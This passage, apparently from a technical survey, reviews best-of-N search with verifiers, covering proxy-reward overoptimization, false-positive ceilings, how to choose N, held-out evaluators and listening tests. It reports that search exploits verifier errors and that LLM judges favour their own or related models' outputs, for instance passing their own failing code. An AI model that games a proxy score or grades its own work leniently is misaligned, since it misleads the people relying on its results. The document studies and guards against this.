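Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N they tried.

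This peak score grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, the first 10,000 or so comparisons bring half of the improvement, and the remaining 290,000 bring the other half. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted equally well, and it also implies sharply diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

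Their theory relates the amount of data to the amount of useful search. In a simplified model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the others. Quality can therefore rise by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however well the proxy learns. Search also limits the gain to σ√(2K), where K is its KL divergence from the base model. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the limit from the data is the lower of the two, and further search risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

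For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so under this limit the useful N grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The N that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable grows more slowly, with the square root of that number. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore support between three and ten times as many candidates. An operator can't calculate N directly from this, because nobody knows p for a real verifier and the fitted curves describe the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs.

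### The contest between the top scores

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain why only some verifiers produce a peak on tasks with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Drawing a second candidate improves accuracy only if a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. If this happens with probability q and the generator is right with probability p, the second candidate changes accuracy by p(1−p)(2q−1). When the number of candidates N is very large, typical scores no longer matter, and the selected answer comes from whichever group, right or wrong, produces the more extreme high scores. Selection can therefore help or hurt at two candidates and help or hurt at very large N,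 which gives four patterns.

| Usual winner of a right–wrong pair | Group with the highest extreme scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | rises |
| Wrong | Right | falls, then rises |
| Right | Wrong | rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | falls |

An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first column. It should also compare answers to the same problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a verifier for software repairs ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time when he pooled all tasks, but only 75% of the time within a task. Part of the pooled figure came from the verifier scoring easy tasks higher, which doesn't help in choosing between candidates for one task.

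If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The highest of N normal scores is roughly the average plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal gives the N at which wrong answers catch up:

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Here μ is a group's average score, σ is its standard deviation, and the subscripts c and w mean correct and wrong. If the averages are one point apart, N* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A small difference between verifiers can therefore move the turning point by orders of magnitude, so the best N for one verifier is a poor guide to the best N for another. The formula also leaves out how often the generator is right, and it gives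 a rough crossover point rather than the exact best N.

Yano and colleagues turn it into a stopping rule that needs no labels. They fit two overlapping normal curves to the verifier's scores, assume that the higher-scoring curve represents right answers, and stop sampling once wrong answers are likely to outscore right ones. That assumption fails if a common mistake earns high scores, because the rule will then treat the mistake as a right answer. A curve fitted to ordinary scores also won't reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand outputs.

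### The ceiling set by false positives

Many verifiers for code only pass or fail a candidate, without giving a graded score. A program can keep drawing candidates and testing them until one passes, then deliver that one, but a wrong solution may pass too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that these false positives limit accuracy no matter how much compute is used.

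Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. A draw is then right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)f. If the program continues until it accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

pt / (pt + (1−p)f).

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 83% for a generator that is right 20% of the time and 28% for one that is right 2% of the time. If the search is limited to N attempts, the ceiling is multiplied by the chance that at least one candidate passes. Iyengar proves a more general form of this result. For the same verifier, the table compares coverage with how often the search returns a right answer.

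| N | Coverage, p = 20% | Right answer delivered | Coverage, p = 2% | Right answer delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 54% | 8% | 7% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% | 28% | 19% |
| 64 | 100% | 83% | 73% | 28% |
| 256 | 100% | 83% | 99% | 28% |

For the weaker generator, increasing the number of attempts from 64 to 256 raises coverage from 73% to 99% but barely improves the accuracy of the answers users receive. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, the ceiling on that accuracy would rise only from 28% to 29%. To raise the ceiling to 83%, the verifier would have to accept 0.4% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

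Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an extended version with many more tests, so they used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide which solutions were correct. In one task, the model had to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution also converted every number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

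Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct.

The formula predicts a lower ceiling for weaker models even if the tests catch every model's mistakes equally well. In fact, Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong solutions, perhaps because its mistakes are subtler. A stronger model can still have the higher ceiling because it makes fewer mistakes.

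### When a wrong answer costs more than none

In the table above, accuracy levels off but never falls. Drawing more candidates can still lower the net value of the output when a wrong answer is worse than none, for instance when it puts a security flaw into working software. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even ignoring the compute used, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

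Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why extra attempts soon become harmful. They model 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. After two attempts, almost all the easy tasks have an accepted solution, so about 97% of the tasks without one are hard. On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct solution, which the tests accept, and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that they also accept. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the program should stop after two attempts.

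The best limit on attempts varies between models. As attempts increased, the share of false positives rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore use more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

An answer that passes after many failures is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of wrong answers among those that pass as (1−p)f divided by the pass rate, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct and f is the fraction of wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose f is 0.5% and about 1% of attempts at a difficult problem pass. Wrong answers that pass would then make up about 0.5% of attempts, so about half of the passing answers would be wrong. An operator can limit this risk by capping the number of attempts or by having a person review late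 passes.

### Two hundred solutions, fifty checks each

The results in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) look much more favourable to large searches. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked every solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal proof, looked for errors and judged whether the solution was correct. A solution's score was the share of checks that found it correct. When the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

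The table gives the number of problems solved. AIME, like MATH, is a set of competition problems, and LiveBench is a mixed benchmark.

| Problems | One attempt | Most common answer of 200 | Best-verified of 200 | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

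Accuracy generally improved as the number of sampled solutions rose towards 200, especially when the number of checks also rose. Majority voting levelled off much earlier. On one set of 44 olympiad tasks in LiveBench, verification solved 10 and voting solved 11. Every figure in the table comes from one run, and AIME has only 15 problems, so the large gain on LiveBench Reasoning is the most convincing.

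Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call implicit scaling. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, and also more likely to contain one with careful, complete reasoning, which the verifier can recognise more easily. In support, they show that accuracy rose with pool size even among problems whose pool already contained a correct solution. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since a larger pool usually contains several correct solutions, and the best score among several is higher than the score of one. Both accounts describe the first of Yano and colleagues' four patterns, in which correct answers produce the highest scores.

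### Precision at the top of the scores

These results don't contradict the false-positive ceiling, because one search delivers the first solution the verifier accepts and the other delivers the solution with the highest score. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. In a separate test on AIME problems, a yes-or-no verdict based on 20 checks rejected 7% of right solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones. (Zhao and colleagues call the second of these the false negative rate, the reverse of the usual term.) With those error rates and p = 1/200, the first accepted solution would be right about 6% of the time. But the correct solution scored 0.98 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76, so choosing the top score found the correct one.

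In Iyengar's analysis, if a program delivers any accepted answer, its accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right as it draws more candidates. If it delivers the highest-scoring answer, the limit is instead the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. Unit tests give every passing solution the same top score, so the two shares are equal and the same ceiling applies either way. Averaging 50 checks distinguishes a correct solution that scores 0.98 from another that scores 0.76. With a single check, the two would usually have tied, because the second passes 76% of the time.

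Results with a different verifier, but the same generator and N, support this reading. When the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash checked Pro's solutions, the search solved 84 LiveBench Reasoning problems instead of 97. On MATH it solved 456, four fewer than majority voting. The pools still contained correct solutions to nearly every problem, but Flash ranked them first less often.

More checks don't always help, because a judge can accept the same convincing mistake repeatedly, and different judges can accept it too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one set of MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks can then lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 20% of candidates are right, and the judge accepts them on 90% of calls. It also accepts a tenth of the wrong candidates on 60%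 of calls, and never accepts the rest. With one call per candidate, 79% of accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over many calls, only 71% are, because the vote accepts all the right candidates and all the convincing wrong ones. Ranking candidates by their share of approving calls avoids this particular problem, because the right ones score about 90% and the convincing wrong ones about 60%.

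The studies also tested different ranges of N. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 solutions, half the number at which accuracy peaked for Cobbe and colleagues. Continued improvement up to 200 therefore doesn't rule out a decline starting at 400 or 4,000.

### Where the turning point lies now

Recent work offers rules of thumb, but no number that holds across verifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says reward-model errors start to dominate at about 64 to 256 candidates, but gives no measurement to support this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that sampling up to 256 candidates keeps helping when a verifier is available, while majority voting gets nearly all of its gain from the first few dozen. The benefit with a verifier depends on its ability to recognise the right answer, which is difficult in most practical cases.

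Iyengar ran the broadest test, covering seven benchmarks, 26 models and six kinds of verifier. He compared fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model, with a plan fitted to a small labelled trial, typically 8 to 64 samples per task. The plan came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting.

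Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many candidates a set of tasks needs. Llama 3 8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Drawing more samples helped little on easy problems, and a pool of any size was unlikely to include a correct answer to the hardest ones.

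The evidence supports different limits for different verifiers. A program that delivers anything that passes weak tests may need to stop after two to five attempts if mistakes are serious. A trained verifier can remain useful with hundreds of candidates, and careful repeated checking showed no general decline by 200 candidates. In all these cases the early candidates bring most of the gain, so a trial with up to 256 candidates will usually cover the useful range.

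### Choosing N from a labelled curve

To find the best N for a particular system, an operator can extend the earlier test of a verifier on its winners to a full curve, using a few hundred inputs that played no part in building or tuning the system:

1. Draw 256 candidates for each input and score them all with the verifier.
2. For N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, find the candidate that would win among the first N.
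3. Label each winner with an exact check, or have people judge it without seeing its score or its N.
4. Plot the winners' average verifier score and their average labelled quality against N, doubling N at each step along the axis.
5. Choose the smallest N at which labelled quality has stopped rising by more than the noise.

The selected output's verifier score will rise as the number of candidates, N, grows, even if the verifier is useless, because each larger pool contains the smaller one. A larger N is therefore justified only if quality measured against labels also improves.

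Testing nine values of N takes only about five labels per input on average, because each doubling has a 50% chance of producing a new winner. For 200 inputs, that is about 1,000 labels. If a program can label every candidate, the operator can reduce the noise by averaging over all subsets of size N in the pool, as Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues did. With M candidates sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the i-th wins a random subset of size N with probability C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is least reliable when N is close to M, since nearly every subset then has the same winner.

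Small differences between neighbouring points on the curve are usually within sampling error. If the last doubling of N changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of 200 inputs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Picking the N with the highest measured quality also favours values that scored well by chance, so the procedure takes the smallest N on the flat part of the curve.

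If a wrong answer is worse than none, the second curve should show the share of right answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones, counting refusals as zero. Separate curves for easy and hard inputs also help, because an average can stay flat while one group improves and the other gets worse. A new curve is needed whenever the generator, verifier or type of request changes.

The cost of compute may limit the number of candidates to fewer than would give the best quality. At the prices of the time, 50 checks on each of 200 solutions would have cost Zhao and colleagues about $650 per AIME problem. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks would have cut this to about $200, and using Flash for the checks would have cut it to about $12. Suppose each candidate for an ordinary request costs 0.1 cents and a right answer is worth $1 more than a wrong one. Going from 64 candidates to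 128 then adds 6.4 cents, so accuracy has to rise by at least 6.4 percentage points to cover the cost.

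## Checking whether a gain is real

A labelled curve shows the best N only if the labels are right. For qualities that only people can label reliably, such as the tone of a spoken sentence, an operator can start with cheap automatic checks and then have people listen to or read the outputs.

### Grading with a held-out evaluator

When the same verifier both selects outputs and scores the results, as in some of the Llasa results, its errors count as improvements. A held-out evaluator has different errors, so a gain that appears only in the verifier's scores should disappear when the evaluator scores the same outputs.

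Yu and Kang measured how much the choice of evaluator matters in speech synthesis. They used F5-TTS, which turns random noise into speech much as a diffusion model does. It read 1,127 samples from LibriSpeech-PC, a set of English audiobook recordings, up to 10 times each. The verifiers and graders were speech recognisers from three families. Whisper was trained on transcribed speech, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained mainly on untranscribed speech. Distil-Whisper models are smaller and were trained to imitate Whisper. Each verifier picked the reading with the lowest combined word and character error, and a large model from each family then graded the chosen readings.

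| Selection from 3 candidates | WER, Whisper evaluator | WER, wav2vec 2.0 evaluator | WER, HuBERT evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| wav2vec 2.0 verifier | 1.99% | 1.41% | 1.74% |
| Small Distil-Whisper verifier | 2.04% | 1.50% | 1.77% |
| Large Distil-Whisper verifier | 1.88% | 1.45% | 1.74% |
| Oracle selection | 1.42% | 1.09% | 1.18% |

The oracle gain is the drop from no selection to oracle selection. With the Whisper evaluator, the large Distil-Whisper verifier recovered 26.0% of this gain and the wav2vec verifier recovered 7.9%. With the wav2vec evaluator, the Distil-Whisper verifier recovered 18.2% and the wav2vec verifier 26.1%. With the HuBERT evaluator, both recovered 27.1%. Someone using only the Whisper evaluator would therefore choose a different verifier from someone using only the wav2vec evaluator.

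The differences behind this reversal are small. If the sentences average 20 words, the two verifiers differ by about 25 words across the whole test set under the Whisper evaluator, and by about nine under the wav2vec evaluator. Yu and Kang tested each verifier against no selection but not against the other verifiers. They also give two p-values for the same comparison (0.31 and 0.05 for the wav2vec verifier), so the error rates are a better guide than the significance tests. Model family alone does not easily explain the results for the small Distil-Whisper verifier, which recovered 0.0% of the oracle gain under Whisper and 22.6% under HuBERT.

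The gain depended more on the evaluator as the search grew. Going from no selection to three candidates with the large Distil-Whisper verifier cut the error rate by 0.18 percentage points under Whisper and by 0.125 on average under the other two evaluators. Going from three to ten cut it by another 0.16 points under Whisper but by only 0.035 under the others.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes dividing the gain measured by an uninvolved panel by the gain measured by the verifier. A ratio of 1 means the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means the panel found the outputs worse. Wan and colleagues designed the ratio for training, but it also works for search. With the Whisper evaluator in place of its relative, the ratio is 0.69 for the first three candidates and 0.22 for the next seven. They advise reporting both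 gains alongside the ratio because it is unstable when the gains are small, as they are here.

When the wav2vec verifier selected the outputs, the error rate measured by the Whisper evaluator rose from 1.99% with three candidates to 2.20% with five, then fell to 1.98% with ten. Yu and Kang attribute the rise to using a verifier from another family, but a few badly garbled transcripts could also explain it, since it amounts to fewer than 50 extra word errors if sentences average 20 words.

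### Two recognisers choosing together

Yu and Kang's remedy is to rank the candidates with verifiers from two families, wav2vec 2.0 and large Distil-Whisper. One version averages the two ranks, as in the audio restoration experiments. The other uses the worse of the two ranks, so the winning candidate has to do reasonably well with both recognisers.

| Selection from 10 candidates | WER, Whisper evaluator | WER, wav2vec 2.0 evaluator | WER, HuBERT evaluator | Mean |
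|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% | 1.83% |
| wav2vec 2.0 verifier | 1.98% | 1.40% | 1.72% | 1.70% |
| Large Distil-Whisper verifier | 1.72% | 1.44% | 1.68% | 1.61% |
| Best average rank | 1.81% | 1.41% | 1.60% | 1.61% |
| Best worst rank | 1.80% | 1.40% | 1.62% | 1.61% |

Both ensembles cut the mean error rate from 1.83% to 1.61%, but so did the large Distil-Whisper verifier alone. Two of the three evaluators are related to models in the ensembles, so the mean is not neutral. When measured with HuBERT, which is unrelated to those models, the ensembles' error rate was 0.06 to 0.08 points lower than the single verifier's. That difference is fewer than 20 words, on the same assumption about sentence length. With three candidates, the ensembles had a slightly higher mean error rate than the large Distil-Whisper verifier.

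Yu and Kang tested whether recognisers agree because they represent sound in similar ways. They compared the networks' internal representations using CKA, a measure that is 1 for equivalent representations and near 0 for unrelated ones, and checked whether recognisers with similar representations gave correlated error rates across 13 search set-ups. The small Distil-Whisper and a medium-sized Whisper model had a similarity of 0.98, but their error rates had a correlation of −0.52. The large wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models had a similarity of only 0.55 and a correlation of 0.94.

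The test covered only six pairs of recognisers and 500 samples, but it shows that similar representations don't guarantee similar grades. Yu and Kang suspect that lineage matters instead, so the outputs a model selects get good grades from that model and its close relatives. This would make sense if the large Distil-Whisper learned from the same version of Whisper that did the grading, as its name suggests.

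The study covers one synthesiser and one set of clean audiobook English, and no listeners judged the results. Yu and Kang recommend reporting error rates from at least two recogniser families with separate training lineages, which takes little extra compute. Even unrelated recognisers can miss the same things, such as slurred words and tone of voice.

### Judges that favour their own family

Language models that grade text show a related bias, and the evidence for it is stronger. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from models in four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) that compared answers in pairs. No model judged its own answers, but each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges.

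This comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Comparing how one judge treats different families mixes bias with quality. By that method, Qwen appeared to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes the same objection to simple measures of self-preference and instead compares judges' scores with trusted "gold" judgements. Awuni and colleagues also had human labels for 248 of their pairs, and adjusting for them did not shrink the family effect.

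Newer models have the bias too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.27 places for answers from the judge's model family, but that includes the judge's own answers. Revealing the names slightly weakened the bias, so the judges probably respond to something in the text. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right.

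Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that uncertainty by asking judges whether code would pass particular tests, a criterion that a program can check. When the code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own code as for code from unrelated models. This ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time. Part of the ratio arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but it was still between 7 and 15 among programs of similar difficulty.

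On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was much weaker, and only two of the 12 judges clearly showed it. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Not every model favours itself: *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated a negative self-bias for Llama 3 8B. An operator therefore has to measure a judge's bias instead of assuming a standard correction.

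Self-preference matters most when a report compares a model that uses search with another model, because a judge from the first model's family may favour that model's outputs even without search. If the report compares selected with unselected outputs from one model, the preference applies to both and should mostly cancel.

But a verifier and a judge from the same family can still share a bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could easily predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias. If it does, a verifier could select answers because they are predictable rather than good, and a related judge would favor them for the same reason.

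### Measuring what the verifier ignores

A held-out speech recogniser can show that the words are right, but not that the voice has gone flat. Detecting such changes requires measuring qualities that the verifier doesn't score. For a search that counts word errors, these include pace, pitch range, pauses and emotion. For text, length is an obvious one. In Ansari and colleagues' medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 1.31-place improvement in the ranking.

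Training a speech model to improve one score can make its speech worse in ways that score doesn't measure. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), training on transcription scores kept the speech intelligible but made it nearly monotone. In *HPRO* (2026), an emotional speech system had its lowest word error rate, 3.80%, when trained without the rewards for emotion, but its speech lacked expression. Removing the rewards for content instead raised the error rate to 13.61%. Training can change outputs much more than best-of-N with a few candidates, so these results indicate which side effects to look for after a search, but not how large they will be.

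The measure also has to be sensitive enough to detect a gain. Yu and Kang found that selection hardly changed speaker similarity or the score from UTMOS, a program that predicts listeners' ratings, but they add that both measures may be near the limit of what they can distinguish.

Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, support that caution about UTMOS. For pairs of recordings of the same text, they measured how often a predictor gave the higher score to the recording listeners preferred. UTMOS did so for 89% of pairs in a collection with many audible faults, but for only 51% of pairs from four commercial systems, where picking the longer recording matched listeners' preference 52% of the time.

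The predictors could still detect damage. When Asonitis and colleagues added broadband noise to clean recordings, the predictors scored the originals higher more than 98% of the time. An unchanged UTMOS score is therefore fair evidence that selection hasn't added noise, but it doesn't reliably show that one clean reading is as lively as another.

This check covers only the qualities that somebody measured. If the search makes a speaker sound sarcastic and nobody measures sarcasm, every measurement can stay the same.

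### Comparing with real human outputs

Scoring human recordings with the same evaluator gives a baseline for real speech and a rough idea of the evaluator's error rate. When a search's output scores higher than real speech, as Llasa's did for speaker similarity, someone should listen to the output to find out why before calling it an improvement.

Human outputs are even more useful for traits that have no best value, such as speaking rate. Suppose people read the test sentences at between 2.2 and 3.2 words a second, while the search's readings are nearly all at about 2.1. Each reading may be intelligible, but the search has favoured slow speech. An average can hide a difference from human speech if some readings are too fast and others too slow, so the comparison should cover the whole distribution.

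Comparing synthesised speech with human recordings is cleanest when the text and the speaker are the same. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) describes a reward model that scores each candidate against a human recording of the same sentence by the same speaker. The same pairing works for a final check. If the synthesiser uses a codec, the human recordings should go through it too, or losses from the codec will look like effects of the search.

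However, a candidate that pauses in a different place from the human recording may sound just as natural, so measuring distance from a single recording can penalise a good reading. A search can also select speech that matches human pace and pitch but stresses the wrong word.

### Measuring variety

Search can also make outputs too alike, as it did in the image experiments. To test for this in speech, an operator can run the whole search ten times for each of 50 sentences and measure how much pitch and pace vary among the ten selected readings. The operator can then compare this with the variation among ten unselected readings of the same sentence.

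Selecting outputs by a verifier's score unavoidably narrows their range somewhat. If a trait follows the score exactly and the scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 reduces the trait's standard deviation to about 54% of its original value. If the trait's correlation with the score is 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to about 91%. A trait that loses almost half its spread is therefore probably close to what the verifier selects for.

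Variety between sentences needs its own measurement, because ten readings of one sentence may differ even when every sentence in a chapter is read with the same intonation. A listener would notice the repetition within a few minutes, and comparing pitch patterns across a long passage would reveal it.

Less variety can also be an improvement. Recordings that stop early or repeat a phrase add variety, and a search should remove them. Comparing the selected recordings with error-free recordings from the base model separates this benefit from a real loss of variety. The check doesn't distinguish good variety from bad, so ten different mispronunciations of a name still count as variety.

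### Asking people

Automatic measures can improve together while some aspect of the speech sounds worse to listeners. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026), Mistral's report on its speech synthesiser, gives an example. The model copies a voice from a short clip and uses a method called guidance. At each step it makes one prediction with the information about the text and voice and another without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. A setting called α controls the amount of exaggeration, with none at α = 1.

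As Liu and colleagues raised the guidance setting α, nearly all the automatic metrics improved steadily. The exception was UTMOS-v2, a newer version of the rating predictor. Listeners in internal tests noticed that the speech followed the voice clip too closely and missed emotions implied by the text, though the report gives no figures for these tests. Liu and colleaguesettled on an α of 1.2. This was guidance rather than verifier search, because no verifier chose among candidates, but anyone who had chosen α by word errors and speaker similarity would have set it too high. The report also found that one ElevenLabs model beat another on most automatic metrics but lost to it in human evaluations.

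When Asonitis and colleagues trained a speech model to raise a single predicted quality score, the score similarly rose while independent automatic judges and a human listening test both showed the speech getting worse. *RRPO* (2025), a study of emotional speech, treats listeners' ratings as the deciding evidence on whether a model has exploited its reward. Its listeners rated emotion and naturalness separately, which helps because speech can improve in one while getting worse in the other.

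For best-of-N, a suitable test plays the selected reading and a random candidate from the same pool, in random order and at equal loudness. The listener chooses the better one without knowing which was selected. Both readings have the same text and voice, so a preference for a particular speaker can't decide the result. If listeners truly prefer the selected reading 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance of detection takes about 800 comparisons.

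Listeners may not agree on which recording is better when the speech is clean. Asonitis and colleagues split the 15 listeners for each pair of commercial recordings into two random groups, and the groups' majority choices agreed only 53% of the time. In the collection with more audible faults, such groups agreed 81% of the time. Listeners were also no more likely to prefer the commercial recording with fewer word errors. Once most readings have the right words, reducing word errors further may therefore not matter to listeners.

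Readers of text disagree with each other too. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs. People can also miss factual errors, and a few hundred comparisons may include no examples of a rare fault. Human tests therefore need to be supplemented with exact checks for facts and a separate search for rare failures.

### A reviewer's checklist

A report doesn't have to include every possible check, but its claims should go no further than the checks it includes. Error rates from several unrelated recognisers can support a claim of fewer word errors, but not a claim of better speech. The list below draws partly on the metrics that Wan and colleagues propose for robot verifiers and on Awuni and colleagues' advice for panels of judges. A report on verifier-guided search should state:

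1. The exact generator, verifier and evaluators, including any parent model, family or training data that they share.
2. The search method, the number of candidates, how often the search selects, and how it breaks ties.
3. The total number of outputs generated and scored, with a baseline of one unselected output and, if the claim concerns efficiency, another method that uses the same compute.
4. The data behind the choice of N, verifier and weights, and whether any of it is also in the test set.
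5. Scores from the verifier and from at least one held-out evaluator at several values of N, with the share of the gain that the held-out evaluator confirms.
6. Which figures come from oracle selection, including every case where one model both selected and graded.
7. How often the verifier accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones, as two separate figures, measured on selected outputs as well as random ones.
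8. Results for qualities outside the verifier's score, with evidence that the instruments can detect a change at this level of quality.
9. The same measurements for human outputs after the same processing.
10. The variety among repeated outputs for the same input, with and without selection.
11. For language-model judges, the results in both presentation orders and after removing any judge related to the generator or verifier. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs.
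12. For human tests, the number of people and items, the question they answered, whether they knew which output the search had selected, and how often they agreed.
13. The number of test inputs and independent runs, with a margin of error for the difference between methods on the same inputs.

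## Limiting the unwanted shift

An operator who finds that a search has shifted the outputs too far can draw fewer candidates, which also saves compute. But in best-of-N, N sets both how many chances the search has to find a good output and how strongly it favours the highest scores. Several of the remedies below separate these effects, so that a larger pool no longer means stronger selection. Others give the search extra information about where the verifier is wrong.

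### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates as usual and then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Candidate i has probability

exp(λVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λVⱼ),

where Vᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 10, a candidate that scores 0.9 is about 1,100 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.2, but a candidate that scores 1.0 is only 2.7 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.9. The method therefore discards clearly poor candidates and makes little of small differences near the top. For a fixed λ, the delivered outputs approach the tilted distribution as n grows, so extra candidates stop adding to the shift.

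In the earlier worked example of rise and fall, 20% of outputs are good, but one in a thousand is bad and gets the top score of 1. With 10,000 candidates, best-of-N almost never returns a good output, while soft best-of-n with λ = 10 returns one 98% of the time.

This protection depends on the scale of the scores. If the rare bad outputs scored 3 instead of 1, the search would select them nearly every time at λ = 10. Capping the scores therefore helps here, although it has no effect on best-of-N as long as the ranking stays the same. Replacing each score with its quantile has a similar effect.

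Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N with one setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates, so μ = 15 gives 16 candidates on average. For scores expressed as quantiles, they calculated that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds that of the optimal tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. But best-of-N already comes within about one percentage point of the best possible win rate, which leaves little room for improvement. Best-of-Poisson also still returns the highest-scoring candidate in each pool, and in their experiments its quality rose and fell much as best-of-N's did.

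### When quality turns

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem about the shape of the quality curve. It covers any search with a single strength setting, such as N or μ, under these conditions:

1. A stronger search multiplies probabilities by a factor that rises strictly with the verifier's score.
2. The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with search strength also rises strictly with the score.
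3. Quality is bounded and never negative.

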